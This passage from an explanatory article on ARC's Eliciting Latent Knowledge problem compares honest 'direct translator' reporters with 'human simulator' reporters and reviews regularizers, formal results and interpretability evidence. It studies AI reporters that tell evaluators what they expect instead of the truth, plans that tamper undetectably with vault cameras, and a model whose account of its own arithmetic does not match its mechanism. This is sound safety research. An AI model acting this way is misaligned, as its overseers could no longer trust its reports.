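| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active regions, 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active regions, 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active regions, 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active regions, 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active regions, 2% of steps |
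| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line along the grid | Active regions, 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "stable" are catch-all categories for patterns that the humans cannot explain in more detail. The humans reason much as the predictor does, but with histories of objects. They discard the object histories that would have produced different counts and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They can then answer questions such as whether a certain place will contain a D at a certain time.

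In reality, each object is a precise pattern of cells. The direct translator looks up the pattern for the object in the question and adds up the probabilities of the cell histories that contain it. In simplified pseudocode:

```
direct_translator(cell_histories, object, place, time):
    pattern = look_up_cells(object)
    total = 0
    for each history h in cell_histories:
        if pattern is at place in h at time:
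            total = total + probability(h)
    return total
```

The human simulator never looks for the pattern. It converts each cell history into the counts that humans would see, and then works out what humans would infer from them:

```
human_simulator(cell_histories, object, place, time):
    total = 0
    for each history h in cell_histories:
        counts = what_humans_see(h)
        beliefs = human_inference(counts)
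        for each object history g in beliefs:
            if object is at place in g at time:
                total = total + probability(h) × probability(g)
    return total
```

The difference is easier to see in two formulas, where h is a cell history and P(h) is the predictor's probability for it:

Direct translator: Σ P(h) × [1 if h contains the pattern, otherwise 0]

Human simulator: Σ P(h) × P_human(object | counts in h)

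The reporters disagree when the counts are misleading. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes one such case in an earlier version of the example. Each block there is 10 million cells on a side, and humans see a new frame only once every 100 million steps. The humans want to protect a glider whose path carries information, so they surround it with thick walls of motionless cells. An adversary turns part of a wall into active "soup" that regulates its own cell count. The soup can reach the glider and divert it, but the counts still look like those of an intact wall. A direct translator would report soup, while a human simulator would report a wall.

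### How the two costs grow

To compare the reporters' complexity, Christiano and colleagues assumed that it is simple to extract the counts, to check whether a grid contains a given pattern, and to check whether an object history contains a given object. The comparison then depends on the table that converts objects into cell patterns, which only the direct translator needs, and human inference, which only the simulator needs. The table specifies every cell in a pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. Human inference mainly requires the rules for how objects behave. ARC assumed that these rules grow more slowly than the patterns, because describing the motion of a spaceship with twice as many cells does not take twice as many rules.

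Computation time compares similarly. The direct translator has to compare every cell of the pattern with the grid, so its time is proportional to the pattern's size. The simulator mostly has to check which object histories fit the counts. ARC assumed that if objects were larger, human observations would be correspondingly coarser, so the time for this check would also grow more slowly than the number of cells.

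In an invented example, suppose that for an object made of n cells, translation takes n units and simulation takes 10,000 + 10√n units, where the 10,000 is the fixed amount needed for the human's model. The two amounts are equal when n − 10√n − 10,000 = 0, which gives √n ≈ 105.1 and n ≈ 11,050.

| Cells in the object | Cost of translation | Cost of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 |
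| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 11,050 | about 11,050 | about 11,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

For objects with fewer than about 11,050 cells, a penalty on computation favors the direct translator. Above that size it favors the human simulator, and at a million cells simulation takes one-fiftieth as much computation as translation. Other numbers would move the crossing point, but one will exist whenever the computation needed for translation grows faster with size than that needed for simulation.

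A builder could challenge the assumed growth rates. A large pattern may have a short description if it repeats, and a reporter might identify a pattern from a small sample of its cells. The breaker can answer that some patterns have no short description and that a sample might miss a deliberate imitation. Christiano and colleagues claimed only that objects might have enough cells for translation to require more resources.

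A larger limitation is that the example involves a lower-level mismatch, which ARC considered unlikely and relatively easy to handle. ARC had no comparable worked example of a messy mismatch. It suggested that a real network's messiness might change the size at which a method fails. In a caricature of this idea, a method that works for a Bayes net with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a messy network with up to 10¹², because most of the network's parameters would not describe a single model of the world.

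ARC returned to the same world in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022), where scientists see readings from only two sensors and train a model to predict them. A glider explains why one sensor often fires 100 steps after the other, and this explanation is simple enough for the scientists to study it and realize that a glider is a pattern of five cells. ARC doubted that people would necessarily be able to understand models with trillions of parameters in the same way, and wanted a fully automatic method instead.

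### Why a penalty on complexity fails

The simplest remedy is to add a regularizer to the reporter's training loss:

total loss = loss on answers + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. The two reporters have the same loss on answers, so training favors whichever has the lower penalty.

Christiano and colleagues first considered penalizing the reporter's complexity, for example by the sum of the squares of its parameters. The direct translator seems to have an advantage because it only has to represent how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator must represent all the concepts and the relationships between them. The builder can increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. Even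 one trustworthy narrow reporter could be useful, since developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator stays the same size, but the function that finds diamonds in the predictor can grow more complex without any obvious limit. Eventually that function is more complex than the human's whole model, so the penalty favors the simulator even for this one question.

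The predictor may also contain a detailed model of people, since it has to predict videos that include them. A human simulator that could reuse this model would be even simpler. Christiano had emphasized this danger in earlier work, but the ELK report did not focus on it because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem. The reporter could still build its own model of people, which might be simpler than translation.

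### Why the case against a time penalty was weaker

The hope behind penalizing computation time is similar. The human simulator has to do inference across the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator may only have to look up a few values. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the answer depends on many of them, the direct translator could be slow even if it does very little work on each node.

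This is not conclusive, because inference can be very hard. The direct translator can reuse the hidden causes that the predictor has already inferred, whereas the human simulator has to infer causes again from the video. As predictors become more powerful, the inference that the translator reuses may also become more valuable, so its advantage could last however large the predictor grows.

The breaker replies that the inference problems in training may not be hard enough. If the simulator could do exact inference in the human's net, its running time would be constant, and a sufficiently large predictor would again make translation slower than simulation. Christiano and colleagues agreed that exact inference is implausible in general. Inferring a message from its encrypted form, for example, could take a prohibitive amount of computation. But both reporters might fail on a question about an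 encrypted message, which would give the translator no advantage. The builder would need training questions that are hard to answer by human inference, whose answers the predictor has already computed in its own terms, and for which translation is the shortcut that takes the least computation.

ARC had no such set of questions, but it could not rule one out. It said this counterexample offered "much more hope" than the earlier ones and left the approach open for further research. The approach might still work if the translator were not the fastest reporter. If the fastest reporter had to compute the direct translation as one step, developers might be able to extract that step, which ARC thought would address the hardest part of the problem.

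### A large predictor with a short description

Christiano and colleagues also tried to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test for a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give gibberish if those nodes meant something else in another predictor. The human simulator would give sensible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

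This penalty is based on the idea that a translation also carries information about the predictor. Someone who knows the human's model and how it corresponds to the predictor's model already knows a good deal about the predictor's model. If the translator's parameters can also help specify the predictor, describing the predictor and translator together might take fewer parameters than describing the predictor and simulator together.

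A bad reporter can get around this penalty by memorizing what the predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor and gives a nonsensical answer if that part doesn't match what it memorized. Otherwise it simulates a human. It therefore works with only one predictor. Memorizing a predictor would normally take many parameters, but it takes few if the predictor has a short description. Even a huge Bayes net can have a short description. For example, a Game of Life grid can have any number of cells, all of which follow the same rules.

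This counterexample is incomplete because a realistic predictor must also know how the world is likely to start out. For example, it must know that rooms often contain people, which requires a complex description that includes everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would save the penalty but did not consider the question completely settled.

If the predictor has a short description, the translation might have one too. In ARC's example, the predictor reasons about quarks. A reporter could state a few facts about diamond, such as that it is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then search for a function of the predictor's nodes that fits them. It would not have to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, and its description might be shorter than that of the whole human model. But the search would have to exclude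 the human simulator, which also fits everything people know about diamonds. ARC counted this among its more promising approaches but did not know whether a suitable restriction exists.

The ELK report also suggested preferring reporters whose answers are consistent for a simple reason, instead of reporters that are themselves simple. In December 2022 the Alignment Research Center thought searching for the simplest explanation worked better than its other ways of regularizing reporters, but not always, and it was concentrating on a different approach.

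### What contestants had to assume

In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center turned these counterexamples into a list of nine features that a hard case could have. The right-hand column below gives the main hope that each feature defeats.

| Feature of the hard case | Hope that it defeats |
|---|---|
| The direct translation can be arbitrarily complex | Penalizing complexity |
| The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin | Penalizing complexity |
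| The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each human concept depends on a fixed fraction of it | Penalizing computation time |
| The simulator can easily do inference good enough to match the translator's answers | Penalizing computation time |
| The predictor can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out the truth | Penalizing reporters that read late parts of the computation |
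| The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human's net | Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors |
| Some action sequences lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and people do not suspect | Relying on human labels |
| After tampering, there may be no further action that reveals it | Adding sensors or experiments |
| Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognizably in common with detectable tampering, and its early steps cannot be used for detectable tampering | Generalizing from visible attempts |

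The predictor's net is more complex than the human's but simpler to describe. In the Game of Life, for example, a grid can have far more nodes than a human's list has objects, yet follow rules that are much shorter than the human's theory.

ARC made an exception to the fourth feature, which reflects its doubts about its case against the time penalty. A person questioning the reporter cannot think of questions that require hard inference, but ARC allowed that the designer of the training method might find a trick for generating them.

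ARC also warned entrants to expect counterexamples in which the model does exactly what the loss rewards. It asked anyone who proposed a new regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case that combined all the features, and to confirm that the regularizer favored the direct translator in that case.

### A formal version from 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision node show what information the agent has when it decides.

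In one of ARC's examples, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have the same measurements but did not observe the sunshine directly, so it is a latent variable for them. Their training score can depend only on what they observe, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the score.

Friedl and colleagues distinguished honesty from truthfulness. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

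P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations), for every y′

A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent with enough capability and information to identify the right answer. In that case, developers who can score answers correctly can reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

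Correct feedback during training does not determine how an agent will behave outside it. Friedl and colleagues defined an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider most likely, which generalizes ARC's human simulator to any source of feedback. Suppose an engineer correctly labels code as working or faulty. An agent trained on these labels could learn to predict whether code works, or to predict what the engineer will say. The two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

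They proved two results about this situation:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training score is dishonest, because it copies the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

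The proof of the second result compares two goals, giving the true answer and agreeing with the evaluator. The two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but different ones where the evaluator is wrong. A method that selects agents only for being optimal in training could therefore produce an agent with either goal.

These results support ARC's claim that correct answers in training do not single out an honest reporter. The second result follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, so it makes the claim precise more than it adds evidence. It also does not apply to a method that breaks the tie using complexity, running time or internal structure. Whether such a method would favor the honest agent depends on how translation compares with simulation on those criteria, which Friedl and colleagues did not analyze.

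Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, and said that this leaves out ontology mismatch. Their theorems therefore do not support the claim that translation can be harder than simulation, which still rests on ARC's informal examples. In discussing this limitation, they asked what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

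Christiano and colleagues had no general answer to this. They imagined that the predictor's model and the human's model each correspond to reality in some way, and that direct translation combines the two correspondences, but they could not specify the resulting functions or prove that they exist, so they worked from examples. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a lasting object, but it should answer yes, because that is the human explanation for why the chair looks the same. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair.

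The right answer is less clear if the human concept is itself mistaken. Suppose people believe that a bad vapor, miasma, causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had targeted the people on the guest list, they would want it to say that miasma was not the cause. But they would not accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because the human concept is too poorly developed for the right answer to be unambiguous.

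## Whether neural networks use human concepts

ARC's case against simple interpretability depends on the predictor having concepts very different from ours. ARC told contestants that all of its counterexamples came from an ontology mismatch between two Bayes nets, the predictor's and the human's. If real networks mostly use human concepts, the counterexamples matter much less in practice.

The argument works only if the network's concepts differ so much from human ones that translating a concept such as "diamond" takes more parameters or more computation than simulating a person. An ordinary mismatch is not enough. The network may compute something familiar in an unfamiliar way, or it may have a concept that people lack but could learn, and ARC's rules already allow for people learning new concepts.

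### Training the predictor to use human concepts

The most direct remedy is to prevent the mismatch. In a comment on the prize announcement, Holden Karnofsky suggested adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards it for having human-compatible concepts. In his deliberately cartoonish version, people do "digital neuroscience" on the network, and it scores higher if they find it easy to probe and discover interesting things in it. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would outscore one whose neurons matched no familiar concepts. Developers could then train the predictor hard without its concepts drifting away from ours.

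Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the ELK report with Christiano and Mark Xu, replied that the method would be uncompetitive. The best net for making predictions might be the incomprehensible one that unrestricted gradient descent finds. The proposal amounts to training on

total loss = prediction error + λ × difficulty of reading the network

In an invented example, the best readable predictor has an error of 0.08 and a difficulty of 0, while the best predictor overall is unreadable, with an error of 0.05 and a difficulty of 1. Training produces the unreadable predictor if λ is below 0.03 and the readable one if λ is above 0.03. In the second case, a competitor who leaves out the difficulty term gets a lower error.

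Cotra acknowledged that the idea might work in practice if the loss of performance were small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of system. She compared it to a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that aimed at models whose thoughts people could read. But ARC wanted a solution that didn't need such an agreement.

Karnofsky asked why the same objection did not rule out every other approach. If the human simulator is simpler and faster, he argued, any penalty that favors honesty pushes the reporter toward something slower and more complex, and he asked why that was better than pushing the predictor toward familiar concepts. Xu answered that a slower, more complex reporter would add little to the total complexity and running time, whereas restricting the predictor could make it much less capable. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the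 hope that the reporter's addition would be small, and nobody had measured how much capability a predictor would lose by using human concepts.

Christiano worried instead about how to define the extra term. If it rewards a network for containing interesting things, training will produce neurons designed to look interesting. Developers would want those neurons to play a part in the computation, but ARC had no adequate definition of "play a part". Christiano thought the proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough, though most of the achievement would then be their progress in interpretability. He expected to find counterexamples easily for any concrete version of interpretability available at the time.

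He also said that answering the competitiveness objection would require showing that for every alien model, there is a comprehensible model that performs as well. The only way he could see to argue for this was to construct, for any model, a comprehensible one with similar complexity and the same behavior, which would amount to a general method of interpretation.

Another reader asked ARC for any method that solved ELK but greatly reduced capability. ARC replied that developers could train a model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen, and use science and debate to improve those predictions. Such a model has no hidden knowledge to elicit, because it is trained to predict only conclusions that people could reach. ARC knew of no method that would keep working for arbitrarily capable systems and whose only drawback was a large loss in capability.

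*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) mentions a reason to push a model's concepts away from human ones. A model that could represent only fundamental physics might be less able to model human psychology and manipulate people. This would help ELK in one way, because the predictor would have no ready-made model of people for a human simulator to reuse, but it would also make the translation from physics to diamonds long.

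### Minds that are not Bayes nets

ARC also assumed that the human reasons with a Bayes net. One reader of the prize announcement objected that the report never explained why this was a sensible model of people. ARC's side agreed that real people probably do not reason this way. Cotra treated the assumption as part of the worst case, because beings who reason this way are logically and physically possible. She would not want alignment to fail in a world where their values were the ones that mattered.

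The reader replied that a method that works for Bayes nets might fail for real people, so the Bayes net might not be the worst case. ARC accepted this, but the methods proposed so far already failed on the Bayes net, and if one succeeded, the breaker could introduce a messier model of human thought.

The builder can also use human abilities that a Bayes net leaves out. Several of ARC's own ideas had people learn from experiments or judge how plausible a model's joint predictions were. A builder can therefore defeat a counterexample by pointing to something real people do that helps the training method, but not just by calling the Bayes net unrealistic. ARC had tried other simple models of thought, such as deduction from a set of axioms, and found that essentially the same counterexamples applied. Christiano thought that if identifying the right translation is impossible at all, it is most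 likely also impossible when people reason with Bayes nets.

Another reader noticed that developers in the test case could in principle print out the predictor's net and study it, but nobody knows what a human's net looks like. This makes it harder to match the two nets directly. It also weakens the argument that a human simulator is simple, which relies on comparing translation with a human model whose size nobody has measured.

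### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect capable learners to arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is organized. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his account, an abstraction summarizes the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, someone predicting how a sealed room will affect the temperature of the next room doesn't need to track every air molecule, only a few numbers such as the air's temperature and volume. Wentworth argued that people can often divide the world into parts that have short summaries, and that science could not work as it does unless this were common. He also hypothesized that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

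Wentworth applied the idea to ELK in *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK*, where he treated the general version of the problem as one of the framework's main intended uses. If the things people recognize in the world are natural abstractions, searching for natural abstractions inside the predictor should reveal structure that people can understand.

Wentworth once gave about a 70% chance both that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85%. He was less certain that "human values" are a natural abstraction, but ELK only requires the diamond to be one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he gave about a 10–20% chance that MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was basically right in their disagreement over natural abstraction. He thought this disagreement accounted for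 most of the differences he knew of between their views.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not fully solve the problem of choosing an interpretation. People's beliefs about the diamond also have effects far away, on what they say and do, so "a human thinks there is a diamond" may be a natural abstraction too, and a search could find both that and "there is a diamond". The hypothesis would still help a great deal, because it would leave only a few short candidates and make it unlikely that human and network concepts of ordinary objects differ extremely.

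Wentworth and David Lorell worked out when translation must be possible in *Natural Latents* (2025), which *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research area, lists among its outputs. They considered two agents who give the same probabilities to everything they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations, H a hidden variable in the human's model, and A a hidden variable in the AI's. Suppose that:

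- X₁ alone is enough to work out H, and so is X₂ alone.
- X₁ and X₂ are independent given A, so A accounts for everything the two have in common.

Then H is a function of A. H equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given A, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of A therefore determines the value of H. Wentworth and Lorell also proved versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

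This result is encouraging when the SmartVault has two working cameras. Either camera shows where the diamond is, so any variable that explains why the two pictures agree must contain the diamond's location. After undetectable tampering, though, neither picture reveals the location, and people and the predictor no longer agree about what the pictures are likely to show. The first condition and the assumption of agreement therefore both fail in the case ARC cares about. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, which ARC already grants, and doesn't limit how long the translation is.

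Others doubt that concepts converge across very different learners. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the hypothesis and overlaps heavily with an earlier post, which held that natural abstractions depend on the observer. People in ARC's Game of Life example see only the number of live cells in each block, so they group the world differently from a predictor that tracks every cell.

Language gives another reason to expect overlap. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* considers, and partly accepts, the view that learning a human language simply is learning the concepts it specifies, so that any system that masters a language already has them. A system that predicts text certainly needs some grasp of how people use "diamond". But that grasp is all a human simulator needs, and a system could have it while still representing the vault's contents in other terms, using the human concept only to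 predict what people will write.

### Networks that resemble each other

Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks converge in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They ran two networks on the same set of items and, for each item, found its k nearest neighbors in each network's activations. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbors for item i, the alignment of the networks over N items is

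alignment = (1/N) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means every neighbor is the same in both networks. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more aligned with each other than weaker ones were. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures. Language models that predicted text better were also more aligned with the vision models.

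The alignment score between language and vision networks reached only about 0.16, meaning that they shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbors. This is far above chance, but Huh and colleagues asked whether the remaining gap to a perfect score was noise or a sign of major differences. The trend supports some convergence, but with a score this low, the networks may still have many concepts they do not share.

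Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by training a translator between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent pieces of text. They trained it without any text that both models had embedded, so it had to match the two sets of embeddings by their overall shape. For some pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

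This is similar to de Blanc's idea of matching two models by their structure, and it worked without labels. It is good evidence against a severe mismatch between text models, but all of those models learned from human writing and for similar purposes. A predictor trained on sensor readings to forecast the results of complicated plans is less likely to organize the world as people do. Neither experiment compared a network with a person or looked for information that a network represented and people lacked. They are evidence about ordinary mismatch, and they make an extreme mismatch less likely only to the extent that future predictors resemble current models.

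### How a language model adds

A model can combine familiar concepts in a way that nobody taught it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a clear case in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For parts of the model, they built a more readable substitute made of features that each respond to a recognizable kind of input. They then traced which features contributed to a particular output, and checked the result by changing features inside the original model.

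When the model added 36 and 59, two sets of features worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

The model explained its addition as a person would, but the explanation did not match the mechanism. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from human text but learned to do addition by whatever means reduced its loss. The result resembles the human simulator, since the explanation seems to come from a model of what people write and not from the computation itself. However, the question was about the model's own processing, whereas ELK concerns facts in the world, and the model did report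 the correct sum.

This mechanism gives little support to the case for extreme mismatch. It was unfamiliar, but people understood it quickly once they saw it, because "about 90" and "ends in 5" are ordinary concepts. The same work also found features that the model used across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites.

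A method that breaks activations into recognizable features will mostly report the recognizable ones, so its results are subject to a selection effect. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other prompts may involve concepts no person would recognize, or familiar concepts that the tools were too crude to separate.

### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

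AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is a better test of convergence than a language model because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) trained probes for many human chess concepts and found a broad range of them in the network's activations. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this result, though probes do not show how the network uses the information.

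Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They represented a concept as a direction in the activations and found candidates by optimization, for example by looking for a direction that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines it had considered. They kept a candidate only if it passed two filters:

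- Another network could learn it from examples, as measured by whether its choice of moves improved on new positions that used the concept.
- It contained information that was missing from human games.

Schut and colleagues then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. Schut and colleagues described the study as preliminary, and four players are too few to show how well such teaching works in general.

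The result is a good example of ordinary mismatch. The network had useful concepts that the best human players lacked, and people could learn at least part of them from examples. It is weak evidence about extreme mismatch, because the first filter removed concepts that another network could not learn, leaving those most likely to be teachable to people. A grandmaster may also learn to find the right move without being able to explain the concept. Unlike in the ELK report's diamond example, both chess players can see the whole board, so nobody has to ask the network what the position is.

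None of these experiments found a network in which translating a familiar concept took more computation than simulating a person would, but none was designed to find one. To do so, researchers would need a concept whose true value they knew, a full account of how the network represented it, and a measurement of how much computation a human simulator would use in the same network.

### Objections to the worst-case standard

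Nobody has shown that extreme mismatches occur, so it may seem wasteful to reject methods because they would fail on one. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022) accepted that the problem's practical relevance was unclear, but he worried that this kind of failure would be hard to notice or fix by experiment.

He also defended the standard as a check on theoretical work. Alignment theory has no natural feedback, so a researcher can spend years writing down insights that seem important but never prove useful. With the builder and breaker's game, researchers can expect some progress every day. This is a good reason to use the standard in research, but not a reason for a developer to reject a method that fails only on a contrived predictor.

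In another exchange, Karnofsky asked ARC how likely each of its regularizers was to help. He suspected that in a world where the first ones failed, several of the others would make things worse. A penalty on complexity, for instance, could then favor the human simulator. Christiano thought this was plausible for complexity and, to a lesser extent, for computation time, but not very plausible for the regularizers he found most exciting. He added that ARC's approach was poorly suited to such questions, and that anyone who gave up on the worst case should reason more messily and rely much more on experiments. He expected ARC's theory to contribute to that work mainly by suggesting algorithms and difficulties to look for.

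MIRI's Nate Soares made the opposite criticism in 2022, arguing that ELK avoided the hardest part of alignment. He expected an AI system's abilities to improve suddenly, perhaps through something other than gradient descent, much as human technology advanced through culture rather than genes. The system's concepts might then quickly become unreadable to the reporter. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Researchers could detect hunger and might have decoded most of the visual cortex, but they would find no correct concept of genetic fitness until the animals were suddenly much more capable. A reporter able to follow such a change would have to understand an alien mind, which might itself require a dangerously capable system.

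Christiano replied that Soares was mostly restating that ELK might be unsolvable, without saying why. ELK isolates one concrete difficulty: learning a reporter that describes what the model knows and keeping it up to date as the model changes. He usually considered a single step of gradient descent and asked how to find a good reporter after the step, given a good one before it. The reporter therefore does not have to interpret a fully trained, alien model from scratch. He also considered other sources of new ability, including the model's internal search and new algorithms it designs. Some of these posed real problems, but he thought they resembled the problems of gradient descent, which were the most likely to occur and the sensible place to begin.

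Following the model step by step makes a translation easier to find, since each new translation should be near the last, but it does not make the translation shorter. If the predictor's concepts drift far enough, training may at some point do better by switching to the human simulator, and the switch will not be visible in the loss on checkable questions.

Wentworth joined the discussion on Soares's side. He objected that ARC seemed to assume that stating the problem concretely was not the hard part, and that a method built around known failures would systematically miss unknown ones. Christiano answered with a comparison to cryptography. A cryptographer who finds that an attacker can intercept messages should work on better ways to distribute keys, even though this will not make communication secure in every respect. In Christiano's view, a critic who replies that security is really about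 unknown dangers gives the cryptographer nothing to work on.

Christiano also argued that researchers can construct concrete examples of alien thought. They can take a fact about how to reason that people happened to discover, imagine that people had not discovered it, and ask whether a training method would still produce an honest reporter for a predictor that uses it. They can do the same with invented facts about physics or mathematics. Most of ARC's methods also do not depend on whether a person could explain why the predictor's reasoning works. A penalty on computation time, for example, compares how long two reporters take to run, and this comparison works the same way whether or not people understand the reasoning.

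## Contest proposals that restrict what the reporter can read

The Alignment Research Center grouped the contest entries by the counterexample that defeated them. None of the groups was called interpretability, but several contained proposals that relied on the predictor's internals. The proposals covered here limit which activations the reporter can use, or how sharply its answers can depend on them. Applying such a limit doesn't require knowing what an activation means, so these methods could in principle work even if the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar to people.

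Most of these proposals rely on the order of the predictor's computation. What happens to the diamond affects the video, so the predictor will often compute the diamond's fate before forecasting the video. A direct translator could then find its answer partway through the computation, but a human simulator needs information about what people will see, which the predictor computes last. If developers withhold this later information from the reporter or penalize the reporter for using it, honest answers might become the easiest to produce.

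### The penalty on downstream variables

Christiano and colleagues had already tried this idea in the ELK report. They pictured the predictor's variables in the order it computes them, from upstream to downstream. The forecast video comes last, because nothing more needs computing once the forecast is made. They found it suspicious for a reporter to depend on the video, because an honest reporter should depend on the variables that represent the diamond itself.

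Their method lets the reporter choose which activations to read, and charges it for all the computation that goes into producing them:

total loss = loss on answers + λ × (computation behind the activations read + the reporter's own computation)

Without the last term, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry almost no penalty, and redo the rest of the computation itself. The penalty applies to each question separately, so the reporter does best by keeping its average penalty per question low. The method resembles attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a neural network and preferring the ones that branch off early.

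An appendix to the ELK report gives a neater version for a predictor that generates its variables one after another, using a random number for each. The reporter receives the random numbers, the first part of the video and the action sequence, but none of the variables, so it has to recompute any variable it uses. A later variable takes more computation because the reporter has to compute everything that leads up to it, so a simple penalty on running time is enough.

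Christiano and colleagues illustrated the advantage with a thief who puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond. Long after the thief has gone, the screen rips in view of the camera. Anyone who watches the whole video knows about the theft, so both reporters answer correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor works through 100 moments, each taking one unit of work. The theft happens at moment 40 and the screen rips at moment 90. The direct translator can answer "no" after 40 units. The human simulator has to find out whether any clue will reach the camera, which takes at least 90. The human simulator therefore gets a larger penalty, even though both reporters give the same answer.

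### When people's belief is predictable before the truth

However, the truth does not always come first. Reading each further variable in a huge predictor takes a lot of computation, so a reporter will read gradually from the beginning and stop once reading more would improve its answer too little to justify the extra computation. It also helps to look for shortcuts, such as a quick, rough simulation that sometimes makes the answer clear early on.

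Ideally, the reporter would answer "yes" only when it had an argument that the diamond will be in the room. But it can often stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is there, because showing that at least one of two claims is true is never harder than showing that a particular one is, and is sometimes much easier.

Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a very competent robber who tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and leaves no clue a person could notice. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Just after the tampering, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that nobody will believe it did. A reporter that takes the shortcut stops at that prediction and answers that the diamond is safe. The SmartVault's own actions could also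 tamper with the camera. The system might even select a plan with this kind of tampering because it is the only kind the reporter fails to report.

Training will favor the shortcut only if it saves computation on the training questions. In an invented example, the camera freezes at moment 20 on a picture of the quiet room. Nobody notices, and nobody touches the diamond. When the developers ask whether the diamond is there at moment 60, people correctly answer "yes." The direct translator reads up to moment 60 to check, while the bad reporter stops at moment 20. If one training question in 100 is like this, and both reporters read up to moment 60 on the others, the direct translator reads an average of 60 moments per question and the bad reporter reads 59.6. Even if looking for the shortcut takes as much computation as reading another 0.1 moments on every question, the bad reporter has the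 lower loss.

The builder could try to remove such questions from the training data. But people would have to recognize when they would have given the same answer whatever had happened to the diamond, and they cannot do that reliably if they do not know the camera froze.

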